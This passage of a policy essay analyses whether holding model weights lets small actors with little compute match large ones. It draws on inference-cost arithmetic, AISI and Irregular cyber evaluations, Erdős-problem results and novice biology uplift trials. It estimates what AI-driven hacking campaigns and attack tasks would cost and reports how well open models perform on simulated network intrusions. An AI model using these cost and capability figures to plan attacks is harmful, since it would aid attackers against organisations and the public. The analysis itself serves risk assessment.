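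Advocates can reply that many users will never need to serve a million people. Hugging Face had one set of logs to analyse, and the developer whom Peng and colleagues studied needed only four chips. For users like these, access to a suitable model matters more than a large supply of compute.

Many attackers don't need much compute either, and there may be a lot of them. A thousand groups with $100,000 each can together buy as much inference as one company with $100 million. The number of groups matters for misuse because each one is another chance for a harmful attempt to succeed. It matters less for competition, since the groups can't fund one very large project unless they pool their money.

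The SolarWinds hack, which began in 2019, shows how few targets a capable attacker may pursue. Hackers believed to work for Russia's foreign intelligence service hid a backdoor in a software update that 18,000 organisations downloaded. Nevo said they then installed further malware in just over 200 of them, with a person controlling each attack. Suppose an AI agent did this work and needed 100 million tokens per target. At $344 per target, attacking 200 would cost about $69,000, which a small actor could afford. Attacking all 18,000 would cost about $6.2 million.

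The hackers may have stopped at around 200 organisations because those were the only ones they wanted to spy on. In that case, a small group with the right weights could afford the AI labour for a similar operation. But the hackers may instead have stopped because they didn't have enough people to control more attacks. AI agents would remove that limit, and the number of targets would then depend on how much inference the attacker could buy.

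## The case that the answer depends on how many tasks an actor needs done

The two arguments mostly concern different actors. Researchers who expect advantage to move to compute holders usually picture a commercial service or a national economy, in which one model does millions of tasks. People who think having the weights still lets actors with little compute compete with those that have more usually picture someone who needs only a few tasks done. Both could be right, because an actor with one hard task can spend its whole budget on that task instead of dividing it among a million.

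### Ord's exception for a few tasks

Ord came close to this position in October 2025, when he added an exception for actors who need only a few tasks done. Such an actor can choose a weaker model, perhaps an open-weight one, and let it work for longer.

Elsewhere in the same report, he gives the example of a model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP, which might match one trained with 10²⁷ if it used 10,000 times as much inference. He cites evidence that a tenfold increase in inference can be worth a 3- to 10-fold increase in pre-training. Four tenfold increases would then be worth an 81- to 10,000-fold increase in pre-training, a range that includes the 1,000-fold difference in his example.

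Whether a small actor could pay for 10,000 times as much inference depends on the starting price. If an answer normally costs half a cent, the increase brings it to $50. If a task already uses 100 million tokens and costs $344, the increase brings it to $3.4 million. Ord's exception therefore applies best to tasks on which people currently spend very little.

The extra inference also has to keep improving results. Ord says current methods often reach a plateau that no amount of compute can get past, and that raising it takes substantial research and engineering. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey of research on AI agents, reports that smaller models can beat larger ones on difficult reasoning problems when inference is well allocated, but that this depends on the task and on how the system searches for answers and checks them. A small actor might be able to afford the tokens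 but lack the skill to build such a system.

Ord's appendix shows how the number of tasks affects the total bill. Suppose a developer trains a model with N parameters on D tokens, and the model then does n tasks with T tokens each. Leaving out post-training, the computation over the model's lifetime is roughly proportional to

N × D + n × N × T.

For a model of the GPT-4 generation, Ord sets D at 10 trillion tokens and T at 1,000, so answering questions uses as much computation as pre-training only after 10 billion questions. A developer with a single question could let the model write trillions of tokens without changing the total much, but if there were billions of questions, even doubling T would noticeably raise it.

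A weight holder who didn't train the model pays only for the second part, n × N × T. At $3.44 per million tokens, a trillion tokens cost $3.4 million. That could be a small addition to the developer's training costs, but a small actor couldn't afford it. Concentrating on one task helps a small actor only if the model can solve that task at a price the actor can afford.

### Access and performance

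*Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) describes two effects of cheaper training. Training becomes cheaper as chips and algorithms improve. For example, training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on ImageNet, a standard test, cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021.

The access effect is that more actors can afford to reach a given level of performance. The performance effect is that every budget, including the largest, buys better performance than before. A capability that only the biggest investors have today will spread, but by then the biggest investors will usually have something better. Their lead shrinks on tasks where performance has a ceiling. For example, software has recognised handwritten digits with over 99% accuracy since the early 2000s, so further improvement is worth little.

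Both effects carry over to inference. If we ignore the entry cost, an actor with M dollars and n tasks can use M / (n × c) tokens on each, where c is the price per token. If c falls by a factor of 10, a task that used to cost $100,000 costs $10,000, and more people can afford it. Someone who still spends $100,000 on the task can use 10 times as many tokens.

Inference spending differs from training spending because actors have to divide it among their tasks. A developer trains a model once and can use it for every task, so the developer with the largest training budget usually has the best model. But a company with $1 billion to spend on inference and three million tasks has only about $333 for each, while a group with $10,000 and one task can spend about 30 times as much on it.

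Pilz and colleagues also initially assume that actors use only models they have trained themselves, although they later discuss publication and theft. Two actors with the same weights start from the same capability, and if they also use the same methods, they reach the same plateau.

They also start by assuming that everyone gains equally from greater efficiency. But compute holders pay less per token for inference, so $1 billion buys more than 100,000 times as much as $10,000.

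### Two budgets

Suppose one actor has $10,000, another has $1 billion, and both have the same weights. To keep the example simple, both pay $344 for an attempt that uses 100 million tokens. The small actor can afford 29 attempts, and the large actor can afford 2.9 million. A server with eight H200s would finish the small actor's 29 attempts in about eight days.

Let p be the chance that one attempt succeeds. If the attempts are independent and the actor can recognise a correct result, the chance of solving a single task within k attempts is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ. The table also shows how many of a million equally difficult tasks each actor could expect to solve.

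| Chance of success per attempt | One task, $10,000 | One task, $1 billion | A million tasks, $10,000 | A million tasks, $1 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | almost 100% | almost 100% | about 15 | all |
| 10% | 95% | almost 100% | about 3 | about 291,000 |
| 1% | 25% | almost 100% | 0.3 | about 29,000 |
| 0.01% | 0.3% | almost 100% | 0.003 | about 290 |
| 0% | 0% | 0% | 0 | 0 |

On a single task, the large and small actors do almost equally well if the model succeeds at least one time in 10, and both fail if the model can never do the task. The large actor does better when a success takes hundreds or thousands of attempts. On a million tasks, the large actor solves about 100,000 times as many as the small one, unless it runs out of tasks or the model can't do them.

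If the price falls tenfold, the small actor can afford 290 attempts, and its chance of solving the single task in the 1% row rises from 25% to 95%. The large actor gains almost nothing on that task because it was already nearly certain to succeed. But it can now solve all million tasks in the 10% row, while the small actor can solve about 29.

In reality, the chance of success varies from task to task. An average of 10% could mean a 10% chance on every task, or a 20% chance on half of them and no chance on the rest. In the second case, extra attempts can never solve more than half of the tasks. *Compute-Bounded Security Assurance* (2026), a theoretical paper from the company Bud Ecosystem, shows that we generally can't determine from results at a limited budget whether such a ceiling exists. So if a small actor fails after 29 attempts, we can't tell whether a larger budget would have helped.

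Fogelson, Brown and colleagues (2026), in *Two AI Metrics Diverged*, compare over time an actor whose spending on compute grows exponentially with one whose budget stays fixed, while both benefit from better hardware and algorithms. If the performance measure has an upper limit, as a success rate does, the gap between them eventually shrinks to zero, though it may grow for a long time first. The gap generally persists if the measure has no limit, unless the measure grows more slowly than the logarithm of the logarithm of compute. They prove this for training and then apply the same reasoning to inference on a single task.

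The number of tasks an actor needs done can determine which measure matters. Success rates of 99.9% and 99.9999% are practically the same for an actor with one task, but an actor with a million tasks would have about 1,000 failures at the lower rate and about one at the higher.

Fogelson and colleagues don't say what happens when an actor uses a growing budget to do more tasks instead of spending more on each. They consider this an economic question whose answer will vary between fields. The number of completed tasks grows in proportion to the budget, but their total value may not, because a company may run out of programs worth writing or a spy may run out of organisations worth watching.

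### When an opponent also has compute

The two-budget example covers what each actor can do alone, but the outcome of a contest depends on how they compare. Pilz and colleagues note that a somewhat better chess program consistently beats its opponent even if both play extremely well. They suggest that large investors could use their advantage for defence, for example by fixing software flaws before attackers with weaker models find them. Even if both sides had equally good models, the large investor could run more copies.

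Suppose an attacker and a defender are looking for the same flaw, and each finds it at a rate proportional to its spending. If the attacker spends A and the defender spends D, the attacker's chance of finding it first is A / (A + D). If the attacker spends $10,000 and the defender spends $1 billion, that chance is about one in 100,000.

But the defender may have 100,000 programs to protect. If it divides its larger budget evenly, it spends $10,000 on each, and an attacker who concentrates on one program has a 50% chance of finding a given flaw first. If that program has 10 flaws like this, the attacker has a 99.9% chance of finding at least one first. Sharing repairs helps because one fix protects everyone who installs it, so the defender has to search each program only once, however many people use it.

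A defender has to repair flaws as well as find them. *Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security* (Majumdar and Chavan, 2026) models a defender that invests in finding and repairing weaknesses in an AI system before an attacker decides how hard to search. The defender eventually blocks every attack if the number of possible attacks is fixed, testing always has some chance of finding each one, and repairs work and last. If new attacks keep becoming possible, the defender can eventually block each one and still have others open at any given time. In the paper's numerical experiments, faster repair could shorten a break-in without making it less likely. Shorter break-ins would hurt an attacker who needs access for months more than one who can do the damage in minutes.

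In some fields, the defender may have no good use for extra compute. Pilz and colleagues give the example of a model that predicts which substances are toxic. Even with a very capable model, a defender may not easily find a cure for a poison that someone designed with a weaker one.

### When nobody can check the answer

The table assumes that the actor can recognise a correct result. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) tested how much this matters on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of difficult questions from many academic fields. Six models could submit repeated answers within a budget of five million tokens. Further attempts raised the share of questions they solved by 25.2 percentage points when they received feedback on whether each answer was correct, and by 9.3 points when they did not.

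Even 9.3 points overstates what a user without an answer key would gain, because the researchers counted a question as solved if any of the model's answers was correct, and the user would still have to work out which one. Counting only the first or last answer lowered the scores on most of the benchmarks tested. In a small pilot, using another language model to choose among the answers recovered much of the loss on some benchmarks.

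An imperfect checker may not help much if correct answers are rare. *Compute-Bounded Security Assurance* gives an example in which 1% of answers are correct and the checker accepts 90% of the correct ones and 1% of the wrong ones. It would accept 90 correct answers and 99 wrong ones out of 10,000. Generating a million answers would lengthen the list of accepted answers, but more than half would still be wrong.

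This narrows the gap between the two budgets on a single task, because the large actor can't make good use of 2.9 million attempts. It also weakens Ord's exception, because a small actor can't reliably make up for a weaker model by running it many times. Better weights therefore matter more. A rich actor still has an advantage because it can pay for other kinds of checking, such as laboratory experiments or human experts' time.

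### When only the first result counts

Some results are valuable mainly to whoever gets them first. Pilz and colleagues note that in algorithmic trading, a slightly faster program can take a profit before its competitors react. Fogelson and colleagues explain that their result about shrinking gaps doesn't cover rewards that depend on rank. If a contract always goes to the best performer, an actor with slightly more compute can keep winning it even when the difference in performance is tiny.

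How much speed an actor can buy depends on whether it can divide the work. In the two-budget example, the small actor could rent 29 servers for about six hours for the same total price as one server for eight days, if it could find that many. With a 50% chance of success per attempt, it would almost certainly have a result at about the same time as the large actor. With a 1% chance, the large actor could run 1,000 attempts at once for $344,000 and almost certainly succeed within six hours, while the small actor would fail three times out of four.

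Money buys less speed when a task is one long chain of steps. Serving one user faster on H200s raises the cost per token, and the fastest setting in SemiAnalysis's comparison reached only 92 tokens a second. A large actor would need different chips to go much faster, since more H200s running separate attempts wouldn't shorten the chain.

Many harmful uses don't require the attacker to be first. Fogelson and colleagues point out that much of the harm may come once a model crosses a fixed threshold, such as being able to guide a novice through key steps in making a biological weapon.

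Pilz and colleagues expect large investors to encounter most dangerous capabilities first, which would give governments and developers some time to prepare. This is less certain when the capability depends on inference. Once a developer has published the weights, anyone can be the first to spend $10,000 on a task. To get a warning, the developer would have to think of that task and test the model on it before release, with at least as large a budget.

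## How much capability extra inference spending buys

Extra spending might make no difference until a model has enough tokens to succeed at a task. If reaching that point cost millions of dollars, small actors would be shut out. Alternatively, each increase in the budget might make success a little more likely. If those gains levelled off early, small actors would stay close behind the largest companies. Extra spending might also substitute for a better model, so that someone with old weights could catch up by running them for longer. If that were cheap, the newest weights would be less valuable.

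### Gains beyond the usual budgets

The broadest measurements come from McFadyen and colleagues at AISI, who reported results for 12 models on seven benchmarks in June 2026. They tested only two of the models on all seven. They tested six models, released between May 2025 and March 2026, on the five benchmarks in the table below. The other two benchmarks were cyber tests that AISI had already run.

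Each model made five attempts at every task, with a budget of 5 to 30 million tokens per attempt, or up to 100 million in the cyber tests. When the history grew too long, the software replaced the earlier parts with a summary. On the five main benchmarks, the models could submit answers repeatedly, and the researchers tested the models with and without feedback on each answer.

The table compares the largest budget tested with the top of the range that published evaluations normally use. The last column shows the average gain per tenfold increase between the two budgets.

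| Benchmark | Usual budget (tokens) | Largest budget tested | Average gain in points | Gain per tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 | 6.3 |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 | about 9 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 | 1.0 |
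| HealthBench (medical questions) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 | 0.1 |

AISI's post *More compute, more capability* (July 2026) reports that raising the budget from 1 million to 10 million tokens improved performance by about 25% on two software benchmarks, TerminalBench and SWE-Bench Pro. On TerminalBench, the gain over the usual budget looks small because that budget was already close to the limit, but all six models were still improving at 10 million tokens. On SWE-Bench Pro, most of the benefit came at smaller budgets, and nearly doubling the budget from 16 million tokens added almost nothing. On HealthBench, every model had levelled off within 16,000 tokens.

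The two large gains are the least certain, because they varied widely between models and the FrontierMath result is based on only 12 problems. On Humanity's Last Exam, the extra budget raised scores by 15.5 points for models that received feedback and by 8.3 points for those that did not.

AISI thinks more compute helps most when an agent can check its own work, for example by running code or testing an attack, which a model answering a medical question can't do. When models got no feedback, at least 92% of attempts on every benchmark except TerminalBench ended before the model had used all its tokens, because it kept submitting essentially the same answer. A user with a larger budget running the same software would have gained nothing on those attempts.

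A small actor can afford all these budgets. At $3.44 per million tokens, an attempt costs $34 with 10 million tokens and $103 with 30 million.

### What newer models gain

McFadyen and colleagues also asked why newer models did better. A newer model might solve tasks that its predecessors couldn't (reach), solve the same tasks more often (reliability), or use fewer tokens to solve them (efficiency). To rule out lucky successes, they counted a task as within reach only if the model solved it at least twice.

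Newer models had greater reach on all six benchmarks in this analysis, which excluded the cyber test with a single long task. They were also more reliable on every benchmark except HealthBench, but they used fewer tokens on only four. On FrontierMath, TerminalBench and the shorter cyber tasks, the gains in reach came mostly on harder tasks.

Newer models improved mainly by solving more tasks, rather than by using fewer tokens. Anyone with older weights could have matched a token saving by paying for more inference, but the ability to solve more tasks is harder to match because the older model may not solve a given task at any budget the researchers tried.

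The best way to use a token budget has changed too. Using the same number of tokens for ten short attempts instead of one long one raised the share of Humanity's Last Exam questions solved from 41.7% to 60.6%. On FrontierMath, the share rose only from 62.5% to 65.3%, and three of the newer models did worse with short attempts. Newer models tended to benefit less from short attempts on all five main benchmarks. This reduces the speed advantage that compute holders get from running many attempts at once.

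### Longer tasks need more tokens

AISI also measures models' time horizons on a set of narrow cyber tasks. A time horizon here is the length of task a model completes with an 80% success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. In July 2026, AISI estimated that raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increased the time horizon of frontier models from roughly 2 hours to 14. The 14-hour figure is uncertain because AISI had said in May that the longest task in the set was 12 hours. Unless AISI had since added longer tasks, the figure is an extrapolation.

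To see how token use grows with the length of a task, AISI took the cheapest successful run on each of 78 cyber tasks and 211 software tasks. The software tasks came from METR, a research organisation that measures what AI agents can do. The results roughly follow a power law:

tokens needed = k × (human time)ᵃ,

where k is a constant and a is between about 0.7 and 1.0. If a is 1, a task that takes a person twice as long needs twice as many tokens. If a is 0.7, it needs about 1.6 times as many.

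If tokens were the only obstacle, a budget 20 times as large should therefore have lengthened the horizon at least 20-fold, but the actual increase was about sevenfold. The two measurements aren't strictly comparable, since one uses the success that used the fewest tokens and the other requires success 80% of the time. Still, the difference suggests that models often fail at long tasks for reasons other than running out of tokens. *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026) found the same in a collection of mathematical programming problems. For most models, tokens per correct answer grew more slowly than the time the fastest people needed, but success rates fell to 50% on problems that took those people only a few hours.

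Some tasks do require a minimum inference budget. *The Last Ones*, AISI's simulated attack on a computer network, would take an expert about 20 hours, and no model completed it with a budget below 30 million tokens. That many tokens cost $103, which excludes very few people.

The number of tokens needed for longer tasks is less clear. AISI says an agent uses millions of tokens on an hour-long task and billions on week-long work. But under AISI's own power law, if an hour of work takes 5 million tokens, a 40-hour week should take only 66 million to 200 million. Epoch AI's MirrorCode test gives some support to the estimate of billions. In that test, a recent model used up to a billion tokens to rebuild existing programs, work that would take an engineer weeks. A billion tokens cost $3,440, so a small actor with $100,000 could pay for 29 attempts of that size.

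### Logarithmic returns

In March 2026, AISI and the security company Irregular published an earlier set of cyber results. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reports that each doubling of the token budget raised the success rate by about the same number of percentage points. These returns are logarithmic, so each further point costs more than the last.

AISI gives the example of a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and 30% of the time with 50 million, a gain of 5.4 percentage points per doubling. If the pattern continued, an actor who spent $100,000 on one such task could buy 29 billion tokens, or 9.2 more doublings, and would succeed about 79% of the time. Reaching 100% would take about 410 billion tokens and cost $1.4 million. A company with $1 billion, 10,000 times the smaller actor's budget, would therefore be only 1.3 times as likely to succeed.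 Real results are unlikely to follow this line so far beyond the tested range, but in most cases where they didn't, the success rate would level off sooner and the company would have even less to gain.

Long attempts also become wasteful. Irregular divides the total cost of all attempts by the number of successes. This cost per success is high when the budget is too small for the model to finish, falls as the budget grows, then rises again as more tokens go to attempts in which the model has already made a fatal mistake.

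Logarithmic returns are less reassuring for a small actor competing for the best result. In *When Agents Slow Down*, Liu, Mang and colleagues (2026) gave four commercial agents up to 100 million tokens on each of 14 problems with no known best answer, such as making a program run faster. They compared the best solutions at different budgets, counting only which was better, not by how much.

They used repeated independent attempts as a yardstick. Suppose one actor makes n attempts and another makes m, all equally good on average. The best of the n + m attempts is equally likely to be any of them, so the first actor has made it with probability

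n / (n + m).

An actor with 10 times as many attempts therefore wins 10 times out of 11.

At smaller budgets, several of the agents improved faster than they would have by starting over, because they could build on earlier work. By the largest budgets, all four were improving more slowly than if they had started over. On a shape-packing puzzle, Moonshot's coding agent reached this turning point at 38 million tokens. Liu and colleagues then divided 100 million tokens among three sessions and kept the best result. According to their ratings, this would beat a single long session about 82% of the time and ten short sessions about 89% of the time.

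Newer models benefit less from short attempts and need long ones to make progress, but beyond some tens of millions of tokens it may be better to start again. Better results were still possible on the tasks after agents levelled off. In one programming contest, the 10 best human contestants kept improving for days and overtook the agents.

### Trading training for inference

An actor with an older or smaller model could still try to catch up by using more tokens. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) has proposed an international ban on training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, and Ruiloba Portilla, while a fellow with its governance team, examined whether developers could get around such a limit by using more inference. He estimates that a model trained with a tenth of the compute needs about 25 times as much inference to match one trained with the full amount, or 14 times on his own figures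 for science questions.

Suppose a model trained with 10²⁵ FLOP solves a task with 10 million tokens for $34. The table shows what the same result would cost with less training, if the exchange rate and the price per token stayed the same.

| Training compute | Cost if each step takes 25 times the tokens | Cost if each step takes 14 times the tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 10²⁵ FLOP | $34 | $34 |
| 10²⁴ FLOP | $864 | $495 |
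| 10²³ FLOP | $21,700 | $7,100 |
| 10²² FLOP | $545,000 | $102,000 |

At these rates, a small actor with $100,000 could make up for a 100-fold difference in training on four to 14 tasks, but not quite for a 1,000-fold difference on even one. A company with a million tasks would see its bill rise from $34 million to at least $495 million after the first step, so it would usually do better to train or buy a better model. Extra inference is therefore a more practical substitute for a better model for people who need only a few tasks done.

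The true cost would be somewhat lower, because models trained with less compute usually have fewer parameters and cost less per token. The difference can be small. OpenAI used about nine times as much compute to train gpt-oss-120b as gpt-oss-20b, but the larger model uses only 1.4 times as many parameters for each token.

The exchange rate applies only while the weaker model is still improving. Once its results plateau, more tokens don't help and the costs in the table no longer apply. In the cyber results that McFadyen and colleagues analysed, Anthropic's Sonnet 4.5 levelled off on *The Last Ones* within 100 million tokens, probably because it lacked the ability to go further. The newer Mythos Preview levelled off only after completing most of the 32 steps, and paying for more of the same Sonnet 4.5 runs could not have matched that result. Three other models were still improving at the limit.

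Weaker models also tend to gain less from extra tokens on the hardest tasks, where substituting tokens for a stronger model would be most valuable. Ruiloba Portilla found that on SciCode, a test of scientific programming, the larger gpt-oss model gained about five times as much per additional token as the smaller one. On tau2-bench, an easier test, the smaller model gained more, perhaps because the larger one already did well without extra tokens.

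McFadyen and colleagues warn that the agent software may cause a plateau by handling long histories badly or stopping the model too early. Better software could then raise the plateau without new weights. The researchers used deliberately simple methods, so their results are a lower limit on what each model can do.

### What $220,000 bought in mathematics

Epoch AI has tested the effect of spending much larger sums on problems at the edge of the best models' abilities. Its *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (September 2026) describes a benchmark of 68 unsolved problems that the mathematician Paul Erdős posed or popularised. Thomas Bloom, who runs a website about Erdős's problems, chose them for their importance and difficulty. A model must write a proof or disproof in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step.

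These problems should be well suited to heavy inference because proofs can be checked perfectly, but writing a proof in Lean can be harder than finding it. An OpenAI model's 18-page solution to an earlier Erdős problem grew to 1.2 million lines in Lean. A user who accepts an ordinary written proof might therefore pay much less.

In *FrontierMath Erdős*, five models each made one attempt per problem, with a limit of $300 and 72 hours per attempt. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved two problems, for $218 and $247. GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Fable 5 solved none. The paper puts the expected cost of a solution at about $10,000, which is $300 divided by a success rate of 3%. It also explains that Astra's price was still unknown during the test, and that its failed attempts actually cost $545 to $572 each. Astra's run therefore probably cost about $37,000 rather than the reported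 $20,000.

Epoch AI then made more attempts with Astra, often with larger budgets or a different agent setup. Astra solved five problems across all attempts, which cost more than $220,000 in total. By Epoch AI's figures, the first two cost about $10,000 each and the other three about $67,000 each. The comparison is rough because the extra attempts weren't systematic and some repeated problems that Astra had already solved.

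Individual solutions were cheap, at $47 to $1,384. Astra solved one problem in all six attempts and another in all four, but failed in at least half of its attempts at each of the other three problems it solved. The 14 successful attempts cost less than $4,600 in total, about 2% of all spending. Most of the money went on finding out which problems Astra could solve. It solved none of 56 remaining problems in 172 completed attempts, although two to five attempts per problem are too few to show that it never would.

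OpenAI had reported similarly low costs in August. *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, by thezvi, quotes the company's estimate that the tokens needed to find the solutions would cost roughly $2,000 in total at GPT-5.6 Sol's prices. It isn't clear whether the estimate includes failed attempts.

A small group with Astra's weights could therefore have produced a publishable result for a few hundred dollars if it had picked the right problem, but it could also have spent its entire budget and found nothing. A compute holder can try all 68 problems and keep any results it gets. That is an advantage in research, where any important result is welcome, but it matters less to someone who needs the answer to one particular problem.

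Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports that mathematicians and AI systems had solved 17 of the 68 problems by 29 October. Many of the solutions came from OpenAI's release of more than 700 proofs that month. Epoch AI had complained in September that AI companies disclose little about how they get such results, so it's hard to tell how much of OpenAI's success came from a better model and how much from heavier spending.

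### Who benefits from the extra tokens

Logarithmic returns favour a small actor who needs one success and has the same weights as its rival. In AISI's March tests, however, newer models gained more than older ones from larger budgets, which favours whoever has the newest weights. In July, AISI found that horizons among the past year's best models grew about 60% faster when measured with 50 million tokens instead of 2.5 million. Someone who relies on year-old open weights therefore falls further behind at high budgets than at low ones.

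But 50 million tokens cost only $172, so if a developer publishes its best model or a thief steals it, a small actor can afford nearly all of the improvement that AISI measured. On single tasks, the evidence so far supports the view that having the weights lets small actors nearly match large ones, provided the weights are recent.

The argument that inference scaling favors compute holders depends more on larger budgets. If the useful token budget keeps growing, as it has in Ruiloba Portilla's data, a future model might need 100 billion tokens to reach its best performance on a task. Each attempt would cost $344,000 unless prices fall, and only actors with both the weights and a lot of compute would see the model's full capability. Most of the tests described here stopped at or below 100 million tokens, which cost $344, so they provide little evidence about what a company could achieve by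 spending 1,000 times as much on one task.

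## Whether harmful uses need long and costly reasoning

Extra inference often improves results, but this keeps dangerous capabilities away from small actors only if harmful uses need a lot of it. The amount needed varies widely. Someone stuck on one step of a plan may want a few good answers. Breaking into a particular company's network is one long project. A fraudster repeats a short task against thousands of victims. A government that wants to watch its whole population needs many agents running continuously.

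The table gives an example of each, at the usual $3.44 per million tokens. The token counts are only illustrations.

| Demand | Example | Total tokens | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| A few good answers | 20 questions, 1 million tokens each | 20 million | $69 |
| One long project | One attempt of 1 billion tokens | 1 billion | $3,440 |
| Mass repetition | 100,000 targets, 1 million tokens each | 100 billion | $344,000 |
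| Standing fleet | 1,000 agents, each using 1 million tokens an hour for a year | 8.8 trillion | $30 million |

A small actor can easily pay for a few answers or one long project. With $100,000, it could keep only three of the thousand agents running for a year. Whether it can afford to repeat a task across many targets depends on how much work each target takes. If a fraudulent message needs 10,000 tokens instead of a million, 100,000 messages cost $3,440.

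Paying for the tokens may not be enough, however. The model has to be good enough for the task, and the user may need skills or materials that inference can't supply.

### What an AI agent costs in cyber tests

The best cost figures come from cybersecurity. In the March 2026 study by AISI and Irregular, models attempted separate tasks that tested particular attacking skills. AISI stopped each run at 50 million tokens, and runs cost about $10 on average and always less than $60. Irregular limited its runs to 1,000 steps and paid under $1 on average for easier challenges, up to $20 for medium and most hard ones, and close to $100 for some of the hardest. Larger budgets did help, since the models solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only when the limit rose from 10 million tokens to 50 million.

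An attacker who fails can usually try again, so the price of one run matters less than the cost per success. If attempts are independent, this equals

average cost of an attempt ÷ chance of success.

The next table shows how this changes with the budget, using AISI's example of a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and 30% of the time with 50 million. It assumes that each doubling of the budget adds the same number of percentage points to the success rate and that every attempt uses its whole budget.

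| Tokens per attempt | Chance of success | Tokens per success | Cost per success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.25 million | 1.3% | 93 million | $319 |
| 2 million | 5% | 40 million | $138 |
| 3 million | 8.1% | 37 million | $127 |
| 10 million | 17.5% | 57 million | $197 |
| 50 million | 30% | 167 million | $573 |

The number of tokens used per success is lowest when each attempt has a budget of about 3 million tokens, because beyond that the budget grows faster than the chance of success. An attacker who can keep trying would therefore do best with many short attempts.

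At $3.44 per million tokens, a full 50-million-token run would cost $172. Actual costs should be lower, because successful runs end early and providers charge less for text that agents re-read. AISI's average was about $10.

But attempts may not be independent. Models solved some tasks only with more than 10 million tokens, which suggests that repeated short attempts at some tasks may never succeed. Such tasks need longer attempts or a better model. Even so, 10 runs at AISI's highest cost would come to less than $600, so money doesn't stop someone from using AI on a single task of this kind.

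### Where the open models stalled

In AISI's July 2026 comparison on 70 narrow cyber tasks, the open-weight GLM-5.2 performed about as well as the best closed models released four months earlier, and DeepSeek V4-Pro matched Claude Opus 4.5, which was five months older. Each open model still matched the same closed models when AISI raised the limit from 2.5 million tokens per attempt to 50 million. The open models that AISI tested in 2025 were six to ten months behind closed models.

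The open models were also cheaper on tasks that both models in a pair solved every time. GLM-5.2 cost $6.12 per task, compared with $15.17 for Opus 4.6, and DeepSeek V4-Pro cost $0.28, compared with $12.50 for Opus 4.5.

The open-weight models did less well on long attack simulations, where each run could use up to 100 million tokens. On *The Last Ones*, the 32-step network attack, GLM-5.2 got about as far as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. It kept up with the newer Opus 4.6 until step 11 and then stalled. DeepSeek V4-Pro didn't get as far as Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and had not been among the best cyber models of its time. Overall, AISI put the lag at four to seven months, though it had fewer simulations than narrow tasks and treats them as weaker evidence.

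At the developers' advertised prices, an attacker could run DeepSeek V4-Pro 71 times, at $1.19 each, for the $85 that one full Opus run cost. If the model always stalls at the same step, the other 70 runs are useless. AISI couldn't tell whether the models stalled because they lacked the cyber skill or because they couldn't keep track of a long plan.

The simulations were easier than many real attacks. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* describes them as small, undefended networks that the attacker has already entered. There was no penalty for setting off alerts. In a real network, an agent that spends 100 million tokens trying one thing after another gives the defenders many chances to notice it. Long runs may therefore be worth less to an attacker than these tests suggest.

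The gap between open and closed models remained large on long attacks later in the year. The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* reports that GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from August 2026, completed three of 13 multi-stage attacks at least once in Irregular's tests. This was the best result Irregular had recorded for an open model. OpenAI's closed GPT-6 Astra completed nine of 10 in a different test. Anthropic found almost no gap in the narrower skill of writing working attacks against known types of flaw, where GLM-5.3 succeeded in 12% of attempts and Anthropic's own restricted model, Mythos, in 14%. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology estimated that GLM-5.3 was about four months behind the leading American systems.

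In a long attack on one organisation, the quality of the model weights limits a small actor more than the price of tokens does. The attacker may also need the skill to get into the network, avoid detection and take over when the agent gets stuck. Stealing a better model would help with much of this, but buying more inference for a weaker one might not.

### Biology and the limits of advice

Ord illustrates his exception for actors with only a few tasks using the example of someone looking for information on a chemical or biological weapon. The inference would be cheap, but the person would still have to carry out the instructions in a laboratory.

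Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested how much AI helps with laboratory work. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience attempted five tasks that together resemble the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence. The researchers used harmless substitutes for anything dangerous. They randomly assigned 77 participants to use the internet and the leading AI models of the time, with the safety filters off, and the other 76 to use only the internet.

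Four people in the AI group (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five in the internet group (6.6%), a difference that could easily be due to chance. The AI group had higher success rates on four of the five individual tasks. The clearest difference was in growing cells, where 68.8% succeeded with AI and 55.3% without, but even this was not statistically significant. The researchers later combined the results and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62.

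So few people finished the core tasks that the trial could easily have missed a real benefit. If AI had doubled the odds of success, the trial would have had only a 36% chance of detecting the effect.

The trial provides even less evidence about the value of spending more on inference. The researchers randomly decided who could use AI, but participants chose how much to use it. Their totals over the eight weeks ranged from almost nothing to 1.4 million tokens. The highest total would cost less than $5 at $3.44 per million tokens, and is far below the tens of millions that an agent can use on one cyber task. Participants who used AI more were not significantly more likely to succeed at growing cells, but those who struggled may have asked more questions, which could hide a benefit.

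More inference or newer models might have prevented some of the failures. On the task that required analysing genetic sequences, the models often gave wrong answers, and novices may not have known enough to spot them. An agent doing a cyber task can often find out within seconds whether its attempt worked, whereas a wrong answer in a laboratory may waste days of work before anyone notices. Participants in both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource, probably because some techniques are easier to learn by watching than by reading.

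AI seems to help novices more when they can do the whole task on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), access to AI raised novices' accuracy on a set of biology tests from about 5% to over 17%. Access made little difference on one test that required long written answers about viruses.

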